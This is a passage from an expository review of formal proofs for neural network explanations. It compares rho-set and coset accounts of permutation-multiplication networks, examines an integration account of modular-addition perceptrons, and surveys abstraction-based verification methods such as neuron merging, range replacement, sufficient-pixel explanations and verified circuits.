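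Gross and colleagues also never managed to compress the copying table, which all of their sub-cubic proofs work out in full, even though "it copies the number" sounds like the easiest part of the explanation. They suspect they failed partly because they don't understand how the weights pass 64 different numbers through only 32 activations.

They suggest handling the leftovers that might add up with a heuristic estimate instead of a worst-case bound. Other researchers have since tried to make such an estimate for the same network.

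## Can a proof tell a better explanation from a worse one?

The max-of-four study left open whether proofs help researchers choose between rival explanations. Wu and colleagues studied a better test case, the small algebraic networks for which two earlier papers had described different algorithms. They worked out a third explanation, wrote verifiers for it and for one of the earlier two, and compared the results on 100 networks.

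### Multiplying permutations

Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, each called a permutation. Carrying out one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. The notation xy means "y first, then x". If y swaps positions 1 and 2 and x swaps positions 2 and 3, then xy moves the card in position 1 to position 3. One permutation, the identity, leaves every card in place, and every permutation has an inverse that undoes it. A set of operations with these properties is a group.

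The networks receive two permutations, x and y, and have to pick out xy from the 120 possible answers. There are 120² = 14,400 pairs of inputs, and the networks saw 40% of them in training. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and scores a possible answer z like this:

logit(z) = bias(z) + the sum over all neurons of out(z) × ReLU[left(x) + right(y)]

Each neuron has its own "left", "right" and "out" lists, each with one number per permutation. The neuron adds its "left" number for x to its "right" number for y, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by its "out" number for z. The dispute is about how lists like these can produce the product of two permutations.

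### Matrices or cosets

The explanation in *A Toy Model of Universality* uses representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the product of the two permutations. The simplest one for five cards uses 5 × 5 matrices of zeros and ones, with a one in row i and column k if the permutation moves the card in position k to position i. The diagonal then sums to the number of cards that stay in place, which is 5 for the identity and at most 3 for any other permutation.

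A network could use this to find the product by multiplying the matrices for x, y and the inverse of z, then adding up the diagonal. The sum is largest when z = xy, because z's inverse then cancels the other two. According to the paper, the networks do this with slightly smaller matrices, using the ReLUs for the multiplication. In one network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

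*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reports a search for this matrix multiplication in networks of the same kind that found it only in a trivial case with 1 × 1 matrices. The neurons seemed to sort permutations into cosets instead. A coset is built from a smaller group inside the group, such as the 24 permutations that leave position 5 alone. Following each of these with a swap of positions 1 and 5 gives one coset, the 24 permutations that move the card in position 5 to position 1.

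The paper gives an example of a neuron that detects this coset. It uses five numbers, one for each position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

For x, the neuron looks up the number of the position from which x moves a card to position 1. For y, it looks up the number of the position to which y moves the card in position 5, and reverses its sign. If xy moves the card from position 5 to position 1, the two positions are the same, so the numbers cancel and the neuron outputs zero. Otherwise the numbers don't cancel. The ReLU discards negative sums, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed to handle those cases.

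When either neuron's output is positive, xy does not move the card from 5 to 1, and the "out" numbers lower the logits of the 24 permutations that do. Neurons like these for all 25 pairs of starting and final positions are enough to identify any permutation. Across 228 networks, the vast majority of neurons had "left" and "right" numbers that were almost exactly constant on the cosets of some smaller group.

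### Five shared heights

Wu and colleagues found that both papers had described single neurons correctly. Each neuron's lists fit a single representation and are also constant on cosets. But both had missed how the neurons fit together.

The new explanation is based on what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, where ρ (rho) stands for a representation. A ρ-set is a set of points that the representation's matrices only rearrange among themselves. For four cards, for example, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. For five cards, they are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

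Measuring how high each of the five points lies along a chosen direction gives one height for each card position, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the table above. The new explanation has at least one neuron for each of the 25 combinations of starting and final position, and all these neurons use the same five heights.

The shared heights make it possible to see why the network gets the right answer. Take a possible answer z, and follow one card. After y, the card is in some position. For z to be right, the card has to be in the position from which x moves it to where z puts it. A neuron compares the heights of these two positions and outputs the difference if the needed position is higher, or zero if it isn't. For this representation, the logit works out as

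logit(z) = constant − scale × the sum over the five cards of ReLU[needed height − actual height].

If z is the right answer, every card is where it needs to be, and the network subtracts nothing. If z is wrong, some cards are in the wrong position. The needed and actual positions are both the numbers 1 to 5 in some order, so if one card needs to be lower, another needs to be higher. The network therefore subtracts something from every wrong answer, as long as the five heights are all different.

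The margin is also the same for every input, because changing x and y only changes which card is in which position. With the heights in the table, the closest wrong answers swap two cards at neighbouring heights, which makes the sum 2. Wu and colleagues prove the general version by renaming the points in the formula, after which the logit depends only on the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy.

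This explanation also solves a puzzle from *A Toy Model of Universality*. Networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, although both use matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set has five points for the common representation and ten for the rare one. A full circuit therefore takes 5² = 25 of the 128 available neurons for the common representation and 10² = 100 for the rare one. This is good evidence for ρ-sets, and it doesn't depend on any proof about a network's accuracy.

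### The bounds on 100 networks

The verifier for the ρ-set explanation takes a string that labels each neuron with a representation, a pair of points and a direction. It checks that the points form a ρ-set and that the neurons share one direction, then builds the idealised model and follows the steps described earlier.

The coset verifier takes a string that names a smaller group for each neuron. It builds its idealised model by averaging the neuron's weights over each coset, and it must use the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't specify. For instance, the two neurons in the example above have a combined output of 2, 4, 6 or 8 when xy is outside the coset, so the verifier can rely only on an output of at least 2.

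The coset explanation also doesn't mention the bias, which is large in practice. To avoid penalising the explanation for this, Wu and colleagues trained extra networks without a bias term and ran the coset verifier on those.

They describe no verifier for the representation explanation. That explanation leaves open how the ReLUs multiply the matrices, the step a short proof would need to cover.

The coset verifier gave a bound of 0% in every experiment. Its idealised models had positive margins, but the distances were larger than those margins. The ρ-set verifier gave an average bound of 50.4%. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, which showed that the true accuracy was 100%.

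The average bound of 50.4% is misleading because hardly any network had a bound near it. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and zero for nearly half of them. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and judged that 55 fitted their explanation. The average bound on those was 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the 45 networks that didn't fit must have had an average bound close to zero.

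The time saved is small but should grow with the size of the group, because brute force takes time proportional to the cube of the number of permutations, while the ρ-set verifier's time grows with the square.

In the automatic search for strings, the step that sorts neurons into clusters was fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran the search several times for each network and kept the string that gave the highest bound. Selecting the best result, which would be cherry-picking in most experiments, does no harm here because the verifier is sound, so no string can push the bound above the true accuracy.

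### Networks that work differently

When Wu and colleagues looked into the networks with poor bounds, they found that many of them did not work as the explanation described. There were two kinds of departure:

- In some networks, the neurons did not all share one direction, so they used different sets of heights. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution.
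- In others, neurons were missing for some of the pairs of points. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms.

This is the best evidence in the study that proofs can improve an explanation. All 100 networks were accurate and passed the neuron-by-neuron checks from the two earlier papers. Someone relying on those checks would have concluded that the networks all worked the same way. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gap in their understanding by trying and failing to prove a bound.

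However, the 91.7% is an average over networks selected because they meet the conditions the proof relies on, so a high figure is not surprising. The 50.4% is a fairer measure of how much of the original problem the explanation covers. The explanation covers a similar share or less for other groups. It failed to fit 48% of the networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the alternating group, which consists of the 60 permutations of five objects that take an even number of swaps.

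The success was also limited to accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of adapting the proof to bound the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as whether it is right. Neither gave a meaningful bound, even though the explanation was the same.

Later mathematical work supports part of the ρ-set explanation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how training shapes such networks when they use squaring instead of the ReLU and train on every pair of inputs. They proved that each neuron ends up using essentially a single representation, with its three lists aligned much as Wu and colleagues had observed. For groups like the permutations of five cards, they did not prove that the neurons combine into complete sets of pairs, the condition that failed in some of the 100 networks.

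### Interventions that fit the wrong explanation

The coset explanation seemed well supported before anyone tried to use it in a proof. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reports a series of interventions on 128 networks, each of which had the result the explanation predicted. For example, if a neuron works by cancelling a "left" number against a "right" number, then reversing the sign of one should ruin the network's performance, but reversing both should do no harm.

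Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. These networks cannot be using cosets. The numbers from 0 to 52 form a group under this kind of addition, but 53 is prime, so the only smaller group inside it is the number 0 on its own. The average accuracies were:

| Change to the network | Permutations of five | Addition with remainder 53 |
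|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left side only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sides | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Each intervention has an effect in the same direction in both columns, so the interventions are not evidence for cosets in particular. The effects differ in size, partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time.

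The absolute-value result is the most instructive, because *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* presents it as something the representation explanation does not predict. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which turns negative numbers positive, reduced the loss. Wu and colleagues explain that the ReLU of x equals x/2 + |x|/2, and that in these networks the x/2 parts cancel when the neurons are added up. Using |x| instead therefore roughly doubles the logits, which makes a network that is already right more confident. Any algorithm in which the x/2 parts cancel would show the same effect.

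### What a good or bad bound is worth

Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against it, because the verifier may be the cause. They see the reverse with interventions, where a failed prediction can count heavily against an explanation, but a successful one may fit several explanations equally well.

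The results show why a vacuous bound should count for little. The coset explanation scored 0%, the same as random text would have. Yet its main claim about single neurons is true and follows from the ρ-set explanation, which scored well. The test gives no credit for a correct observation that is not enough for a proof.

So the proofs distinguished the better explanation from the worse one on only about half of the networks. On the rest, both explanations scored 0%, although the ρ-set explanation presumably still describes those networks more fully. The comparison also depended on Wu and colleagues writing a verifier for a rival explanation. The coset result would be more convincing if someone who favoured cosets had tried to write a better verifier and failed.

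### Addition as numerical integration

The second case concerns the multi-layer perceptron, which the max-of-four networks lacked. Gross told Filan that nonlinear steps seem hardest to compress. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to explain a perceptron well enough to bound its output without running it on every input.

The networks add two numbers from 0 to 58 and output the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. They are one-layer transformers whose attention is fixed to weight every input position equally, so a perceptron with 512 neurons does most of the computation.

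Earlier research had explained everything except the perceptron. Spread the numbers evenly around a circle, so that the number a has the angle ka. The constant k, called a frequency, determines how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. Adding two numbers now means adding their angles. The quantity

cos(k(a + b − c))

is largest when c is the right answer, because the angle inside is then zero or a whole number of turns. A network can use this as its logit for c, adding up a few frequencies to make the right answer stand out.

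Networks can compute k(a + b) in at least two ways, which *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares. "Clock" networks multiply the coordinates of the two points, which gives the sum of the angles. "Pizza" networks, including the ones that Yip and colleagues studied, only average the two points. The angle of the average is halfway between theirs, so the perceptron has to double it to get k(a + b). Earlier researchers had confirmed this doubling by running the perceptron on every input, which amounts to a brute-force proof.

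Yip and colleagues found the missing pattern in the weights. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency, and each has an angle φ, its phase, that shifts its input. The phase of its output is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside a factor that is the same for every neuron with that frequency, a neuron contributes

weight × ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ)

to the logit for c. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is close to averaging this expression over all possible values of φ. That average is an integral with an exact answer:

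∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the quantity the network needs. The perceptron estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. The neuron's weight sets the rectangle's width, and the curve's value at the neuron's phase sets its height.

He and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason to expect an even spread of phases. They proved that random starting weights lead to uniformly distributed phases in their simplified networks for groups in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter, such as this one.

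### Bounding the rectangles

The integral makes a short proof possible because each rectangle's error has a simple bound. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so at a distance d from the neuron's phase, the curve differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. For a rectangle of width w centred on its phase, the total error is at most w²/2. Adding these bounds gives a bound on the error of the whole sum.

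None of this depends on a, b or c, so one pass over the neurons bounds the error for every input, in time proportional to the number of neurons. Yip and colleagues add a second term to cover the small differences between each output phase and 2φ.

They express the error as a fraction of the integral's average size. A value of 1 is what someone would get by ignoring the perceptron and guessing zero, so only a bound below 1 is worth anything. The network they studied most closely uses four frequencies:

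| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Yip and colleagues found the actual errors by brute force, and these show that the integral is an excellent description of this part of the network. The proved bounds are roughly ten to sixteen times larger than the actual errors. Most of that gap comes from the uneven distribution of the real rectangles. If 128 neurons, a quarter of the total, had equal widths and perfectly centred phases, the limit above would give about 0.18. In the trained network, some stretches of the curve have too many rectangles and others too few. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to prove this without much more computation.

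The pattern holds in many other networks, but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total. For 295 of these frequencies, the actual errors were small, and the median bound on the integration error was 47% of the integral's average size.

A bound of this kind guarantees much less than the ones in the group study. It covers only one part of the perceptron's output and leaves out the biases and the paths around the perceptron. Yip and colleagues list a bound on the complete logits as future work. Until someone finds one, the integral explanation gives no theorem about how often the network adds correctly.

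### A valid bound and an incomplete explanation

The integral explanation was also missing something important, and the bound gave no sign of it. Averaging two points on a circle has a well-known weakness. If the points are on nearly opposite sides, their average is close to the centre and has hardly any direction left. A pizza network's logits should therefore have the form

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c)),

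where the first factor shrinks towards zero as the points approach opposite sides. A clock network's logits have only the second factor.

When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of their pizza network, the clock formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula. Even the 0.86 is weaker evidence for the pizza formula than it looks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the pizza pattern still explained 81% of the variation in artificial data made to follow the clock pattern exactly.

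The explanation lies in a weaker signal that the first analysis had ignored. Most neurons also respond slightly to a second frequency, which is twice their main one. Yip and colleagues worked out that this adds a term proportional to

−cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c))

to the logits. When the two points are nearly opposite, k(a − b) is close to half a turn and its cosine is close to −1. The extra term then raises the logit of the right answer just where the pizza method is weakest. When the points are close together, the extra term works against the right answer, but the pizza term is then at full strength. The two together vary much less with a − b than the pizza term alone, so the logits look more like a clock's.

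The bound missed this because Yip and colleagues split each ReLU into x/2 + |x|/2, as in the group study, and bounded the integration error only for the |x|/2 part. This was reasonable at the main frequency, where the x/2 part integrates to zero, but in their formula for the second frequency the whole contribution comes through the x/2 part. When they fitted the two formulas to the |x|/2 part alone, the ranking reversed, with 0.99 for pizza and 0.85 for clock. The proof therefore covered a part of the network that does follow the pizza method and left out the part where the correction happened.

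This is consistent with what Wu and colleagues say about tight bounds, because a bound of 0.48 to 0.70 is not tight and does not cover the whole output. But it means that "non-vacuous" is a low standard. The proof succeeded here despite a gap in the explanation that an ordinary curve fit exposed, whereas in the group study a failed proof led researchers to the gap.

A bound like this also cannot show whether integration is the best description of the network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single algorithm for clock and pizza networks, based on approximate cosets. In one pizza network, a neuron that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. This account may well be compatible with integration, since it describes what the neurons respond to, while integration describes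 how their outputs add up. To compare the two by proof, someone would have to write a verifier for each and use both to bound the same property.

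## Can a simpler network stand in for the original in a proof?

Researchers hand-wrote all the verifiers described so far, each for one kind of network and one task. Verification by abstraction is more automatic, because a program builds the simpler object that stands in for the network.

### Calculating with descriptions

The theory behind this is abstract interpretation, which the computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised in the late 1970s. Other researchers have since modelled axioms for mechanistic explanations on it. Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of numbers, such as their signs, instead of the numbers themselves. The signs of two numbers determine the sign of their product, so multiplication loses no precision. But the sum of a positive and a negative number could have either sign, so the analysis has to record "any sign", which is less precise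 but still correct.

For neural networks, a common description is a range of possible values. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a − b), with a between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 2. Then a − b lies between −1 and 3, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the network's output that holds for every input in a region. Testing inputs one at a time can't establish this, because the region contains infinitely many of them.

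Ranges leave out how numbers are related. If a and b are both copies of an input x between 0 and 1, then a − b is always 0, but arithmetic on ranges only shows that it is between −1 and 1. This is an over-approximation, which includes all the true values and some impossible ones. The impossible lists in the max-of-four proofs arose in the same way. A more detailed description, such as a formula that bounds each neuron in terms of x, can preserve the relationship but takes more computation.

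Over-approximation makes a method sound but not complete, which means it may fail to certify some true claims. If the computed output range includes a forbidden value, the network may actually produce that value or the range may be too wide, so the verifier can only return "unknown". Exact verifiers for ReLU networks are complete, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Giving them a smaller network is one way to speed them up.

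### Merging two neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, make networks smaller by merging neurons. To prove that a network's output never goes above some limit, they build a smaller network whose output is at least as high as the original's on every input. If the smaller network stays within the limit, so does the original.

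Take the network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.1x)

for x from 0 to 2. The two neurons do almost the same thing, so we can try merging them. Giving both the larger weight, 1.1, turns the output into

2 × ReLU(1.1x),

which is never below y. It is highest at x = 2, where it equals 4.4. This proves "y is at most 5" with one neuron in place of two.

We cannot use the merged network to prove that y is at most 4.3. The claim is true of the original network, where y never exceeds 4.2, but in the merged network y goes up to 4.4. A verifier would report x = 2 as a counterexample. The original network gives 4.2 at x = 2, so the counterexample is spurious, meaning that it comes from the merge. To prove the claim, we have to undo the merge.

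In a larger network, the program would split a few of the merged neurons, keep the rest merged and try again. It can choose the split so that the spurious counterexample no longer works. This loop, known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, ends when the program proves the claim or finds a counterexample that also works on the original. At worst, the program undoes every merge and returns to the original network, saving no work.

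Proving a lower bound requires the smaller weight. For x from 1 to 2, the network 2 × ReLU(x) is never above y and never below 2, which proves that y is at least 2. The larger weight gives 2 × ReLU(1.1x), whose lowest value on this range is 2.2, so someone might wrongly conclude that y is at least 2.15, when y is only 2.1 at x = 1. Both merged networks closely resemble the original, but the one with the smaller weight is safe only for lower bounds and the one with the larger weight only for upper bounds.

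In a deeper network, raising one neuron may push the output up along one path and down along another, so neither weight is safe. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz therefore start by splitting each neuron into as many as four copies and dividing its outgoing connections among them. Each copy then has only positive or only negative outgoing weights, and raising it moves the output in only one direction. The new network gives exactly the same outputs as the old one but may be up to four times as large. Copies of the same kind in the same layer can then safely be merged. Merging as many as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, though the resulting network may be too coarse to prove much with.

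Elboher and colleagues added the method to an exact verifier called Marabou and tried it on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Marabou did significantly better with abstraction in most cases, and a small abstract network was usually enough to determine whether the property held. *DeepAbstract* (2020) instead groups neurons that behave similarly on some inputs. This is closer to what an interpretability researcher might do, and the smaller networks were almost as accurate as the originals. But neurons that behave similarly on a sample may behave differently on other inputs, so the method needs a further step to show that a result about the smaller network also holds for the original.

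### Replacing neurons with ranges

In 2023, Ladner and Althoff proposed another kind of merging, which several of the later papers use. Their program finds neurons with similar ranges, deletes them, and adds the range of their possible contributions to the next layer. In the example above, the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 2.2 when x is between 0 and 2. Deleting it leaves

ReLU(x) + (something between 0 and 2.2).

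This abstract network outputs a range that always contains y. The top of the range never exceeds 4.2, so the abstract network does prove "y is at most 4.3". The same abstraction also gives lower bounds on y, from the bottom of the range.

The drawback is that the deleted neuron no longer depends on x. At x = 1, the abstract network gives a range of 1 to 3.2 for y, although y is 2.1, so it cannot be used to prove that y is at most 3 whenever x is at most 1. To prove that, the program would have to recompute the neuron's range for x between 0 and 1, which lowers the maximum to 2.1. An abstraction of this kind is therefore specific to a particular region of inputs.

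The method works best when the ranges are narrow. Many networks use sigmoid neurons, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1. For inputs close to one picture, many of these outputs may stay near 1, so replacing the neurons with their ranges loses very little.

### Proofs in two parts

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Some of them therefore produce a formal proof that a separate, simpler program can check. These proofs can be enormous, because Marabou splits the problem into cases and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The verifiers that produce them also do not support abstraction. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose to solve both problems with a proof in two parts:

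1. The property holds of the abstract network.
2. The abstract network covers the original, so whatever holds of it also holds of the original.

For the first part, they adapt the abstract network to Marabou, which requires fixed numbers where the abstract network has ranges. One way is to treat each range as an extra input that can take any value in that range. Marabou can then prove the property as it would for an ordinary network.

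The second part goes through the network layer by layer. The checking program receives both networks, so it does not have to search for neurons to delete. It confirms that the remaining neurons kept their weights and that each added range equals the ranges of the deleted neurons multiplied by their outgoing weights.

The two parts correspond to the margin and the distance in the four-step recipe of Wu and colleagues. As with a false explanation, a badly chosen abstract network can only make the proof fail. Wu and colleagues derived their simple model from an explanation of the algorithm, whereas here a program derives it from the ranges of the neurons.

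Elboher and colleagues have designed this system but have not yet built it or measured any proofs. They expect the proofs to be much shorter because abstract networks have fewer neurons, which is plausible.

### Pixels that fix a prediction

Abstract networks can also help produce explanations with a guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find which parts of an input are enough to determine a network's prediction. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a 7. A set of pixels is sufficient if the network still outputs 7 whenever those pixels keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most a small amount, called the radius. The set of all pixels is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a minimal set, from which no pixel can be dropped without making the set insufficient.

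The usual search starts with all the pixels fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For each pixel, a verifier checks whether the prediction could change if that pixel varied along with those already free, so a single picture requires hundreds of checks. Bassan and colleagues run these checks on an abstract network that gives a range for each logit. A check succeeds if the bottom of the range for 7 is at least as high as the top of the range for every other answer. Any set of pixels sufficient for the abstract network is also sufficient for the original.

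A toy example in the paper, with three input features and two classes, shows that the reverse doesn't hold. With only the third feature fixed, the abstract network gives one class a logit between 4 and 28 and the other a logit between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so the check fails. Taking one neuron out of the merged group narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55, which no longer overlap, and this is enough to show that the third feature alone determines the prediction.

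In the experiments, the program starts with a network that has 10% of the original neurons and adds another 10% whenever it meets a spurious counterexample. The network for handwritten digits had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the networks for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and traffic signs were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The radius was 0.01 for digits and traffic signs. For CIFAR-10 it was only 0.001, because that network was not very robust. These were the average times per image:

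| Images | Pixels | On the original network | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1,838 seconds | 1,181 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds |

Given unlimited time, both searches find the same set of pixels. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the search with abstraction reduced the explanation to 204 pixels on average, and the ordinary search reduced it to 409. Starting with a small network and enlarging it also worked better than using any fixed size. Networks with 10% of the neurons left 507 pixels because their ranges were too wide, while networks with 90% left 373 because each check took too long.

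Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors, a popular method that looks for sufficient features by sampling. It took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images. The comparison is not quite fair, because Anchors aims for features that are nearly always sufficient and offers no guarantee. Still, the results show that agreement on a sample is weak evidence about the worst case.

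For one traffic sign, the program could free the pixels of the red ring at the coarsest level of abstraction, which proves only that the prediction survives changes of up to 0.01 in those pixels. Bassan and colleagues take this to mean that the ring is not very important, but a network could rely heavily on the ring and still tolerate such slight changes. The size of the explanation also depends a great deal on the radius. For digits, it rose from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012, with the same networks and pictures.

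### Reaching a residual network

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) look for the same kind of explanation but free many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately and then freeing all those that pass would be unsound, because changes that are harmless alone may be harmful together. Their method keeps the network's neurons but replaces their exact behaviour with linear bounds, which give the most that varying each pixel could help a wrong answer. It adds up these amounts for the freed pixels, and the total for each wrong answer must stay below how far that answer can rise before it might overtake the right one.

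An example from the paper has two wrong answers, with budgets of 10 and 20, and three pixels:

| Pixel | Cost for the first wrong answer | Cost for the second wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Any one of these pixels fits within both budgets, but all three together would use 12 from the first budget, which is only 10. The program works out what share of each budget a pixel would use and takes the larger share. It starts with the pixel whose larger share is smallest, which is C at 30%. It then adds A, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Adding B as well would exceed the first budget, so B stays in the explanation.

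On a convolutional network for traffic signs, this took 7.4 seconds per image and left 322 features in the explanation, compared with 185 seconds and 338 features for VERIX+, the leading method until then. On another traffic-sign network, the new method was about ten times faster than VERIX+ but left slightly more features, 333 against 313.

The most ambitious test used a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. The network had five convolutional layers and classified CIFAR-10 images, and each of the 1,024 pixels could vary by up to 2/255. The exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of the new method freed only about 5 pixels because the bounds were too loose. The program then calculated tighter bounds by assuming that only a limited number of pixels vary at once, freed as many pixels as those bounds allowed, and repeated the process from there. This freed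 476 pixels on average and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor.

However, Boumazouza and colleagues give a lower average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which adds a final step that tests the remaining pixels one by one. That step can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different sets of images. Either way, the explanation contains about half to three-quarters of the picture. The guarantee holds, but a person looking at such an explanation would learn little about why the network gave its answer.

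### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues applied verification to circuits, which are closer to mechanistic interpretability than pixels are because they describe the network rather than its input. Their program starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time. It keeps a removal only if a verifier confirms that the remaining circuit still matches the original network. The parts are neurons in a network for digits and convolutional filters in the other networks.

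They offer two guarantees. The input guarantee covers every picture within a small radius of a few chosen ones. When the parts outside the circuit are set to zero, the circuit's logit for the right answer must stay within a tolerance of the full network's. The patching guarantee covers only the chosen pictures, but lets the parts outside the circuit take any values they would have on some picture in a given region. The circuit must still stay within the tolerance. This is a pessimal ablation restricted to values that the network can produce.

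To check either guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs, much as the distance step does for an idealised model. For the input guarantee, they compared the results with circuits that the same search found by testing only the chosen pictures, usually three at a time. In the table, "passed" means that a sampled circuit also met the guarantee:

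| Network | Parts | Sampled circuit | Passed | Proved circuit | Time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 parts | 46.5% | 19.2 parts | 50 minutes |
| Digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 parts | 19.2% | 15.8 parts | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 parts | 27.6% | 29.6 parts | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 parts | 9.5% | 6.8 parts | 3 minutes |

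All the proved circuits pass by construction. The more interesting result is that the guarantee required only a few extra parts. The sampled circuits took less than a second to find, and checking more than three pictures would probably have improved them.

The patching guarantee gave similar results. Circuits found by setting the other parts to zero or to their averages met it 33% to 63% of the time. For CIFAR-10, the proved circuits took 90 minutes and contained 66 of the 72 filters on average, so they barely simplified the network.

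For the three classification networks, both guarantees cover only the logit of the right answer, with a tolerance of 2 for digits and CIFAR-10 and 5 for traffic signs. A circuit can therefore meet them and still give a different answer from the network, if some wrong answer has a higher logit in the circuit.

Widening the region makes the circuits larger. For digits, the average circuit grew from 14.5 of the 31 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 28.8 at 0.05. A small circuit for one radius is thus not necessarily the part of the network that recognises the digit, because some of the parts left out may matter if the picture changes a little more.

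### What counts as the smallest circuit

Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things. In their toy example, a network takes two inputs, a and b, and uses XOR to combine six parts, which compute b, a, a, a XOR b, a XOR b, and 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs b.

A circuit made of b and two copies of a gives the right output. Removing any one of these three parts breaks it, so a search that removes one part at a time would stop there, even though b works by itself. The paper proves that this cannot happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Requiring both guarantees together ensures that property under certain conditions, one of which is that the region for patching includes the region for inputs.

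The paper also gives a way to prove that no smaller circuit exists. Suppose removing a certain group of parts always breaks the match with the network, whatever else remains. Every working circuit must then contain at least one part from that group. Given a list of such groups, a program can find the smallest set of parts that includes at least one from each, and no working circuit can be smaller than that set. In tests on 50 pictures of digits, some of the circuits found by the ordinary search were exactly this size.

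Even so, a circuit with no removable parts may give a misleading picture of the network. In the toy example, the parts a and a XOR b also produce b when combined, and neither can be left out. Someone who found this pair would say the network mixes in a and then cancels it, while someone who found the single part b would say the network copies its second input. Both circuits match the network on every input. Méloux and colleagues had the same problem with their 85 circuits, and proving that a circuit matches the network does not solve it.

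### Do these abstractions describe a mechanism?

Merging two neurons can be a small mechanistic explanation, since it rests on the claim that they do nearly the same thing. If the merged network still yields a tight bound for all inputs, that is good evidence that the difference between the neurons doesn't matter for the property.

Most of the merges in these studies mean less than that, because the program chooses them to help the proof. Near one picture, two neurons may both have outputs between 0.9 and 1 although they respond to unrelated patterns. Replacing them with ranges doesn't harm the proof, but treating them as duplicates would give wrong predictions about the network's behaviour on other pictures. When Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz reduce a layer to four neurons, they group the original neurons only by the signs of their weights and by whether each neuron raises or lowers the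 output.

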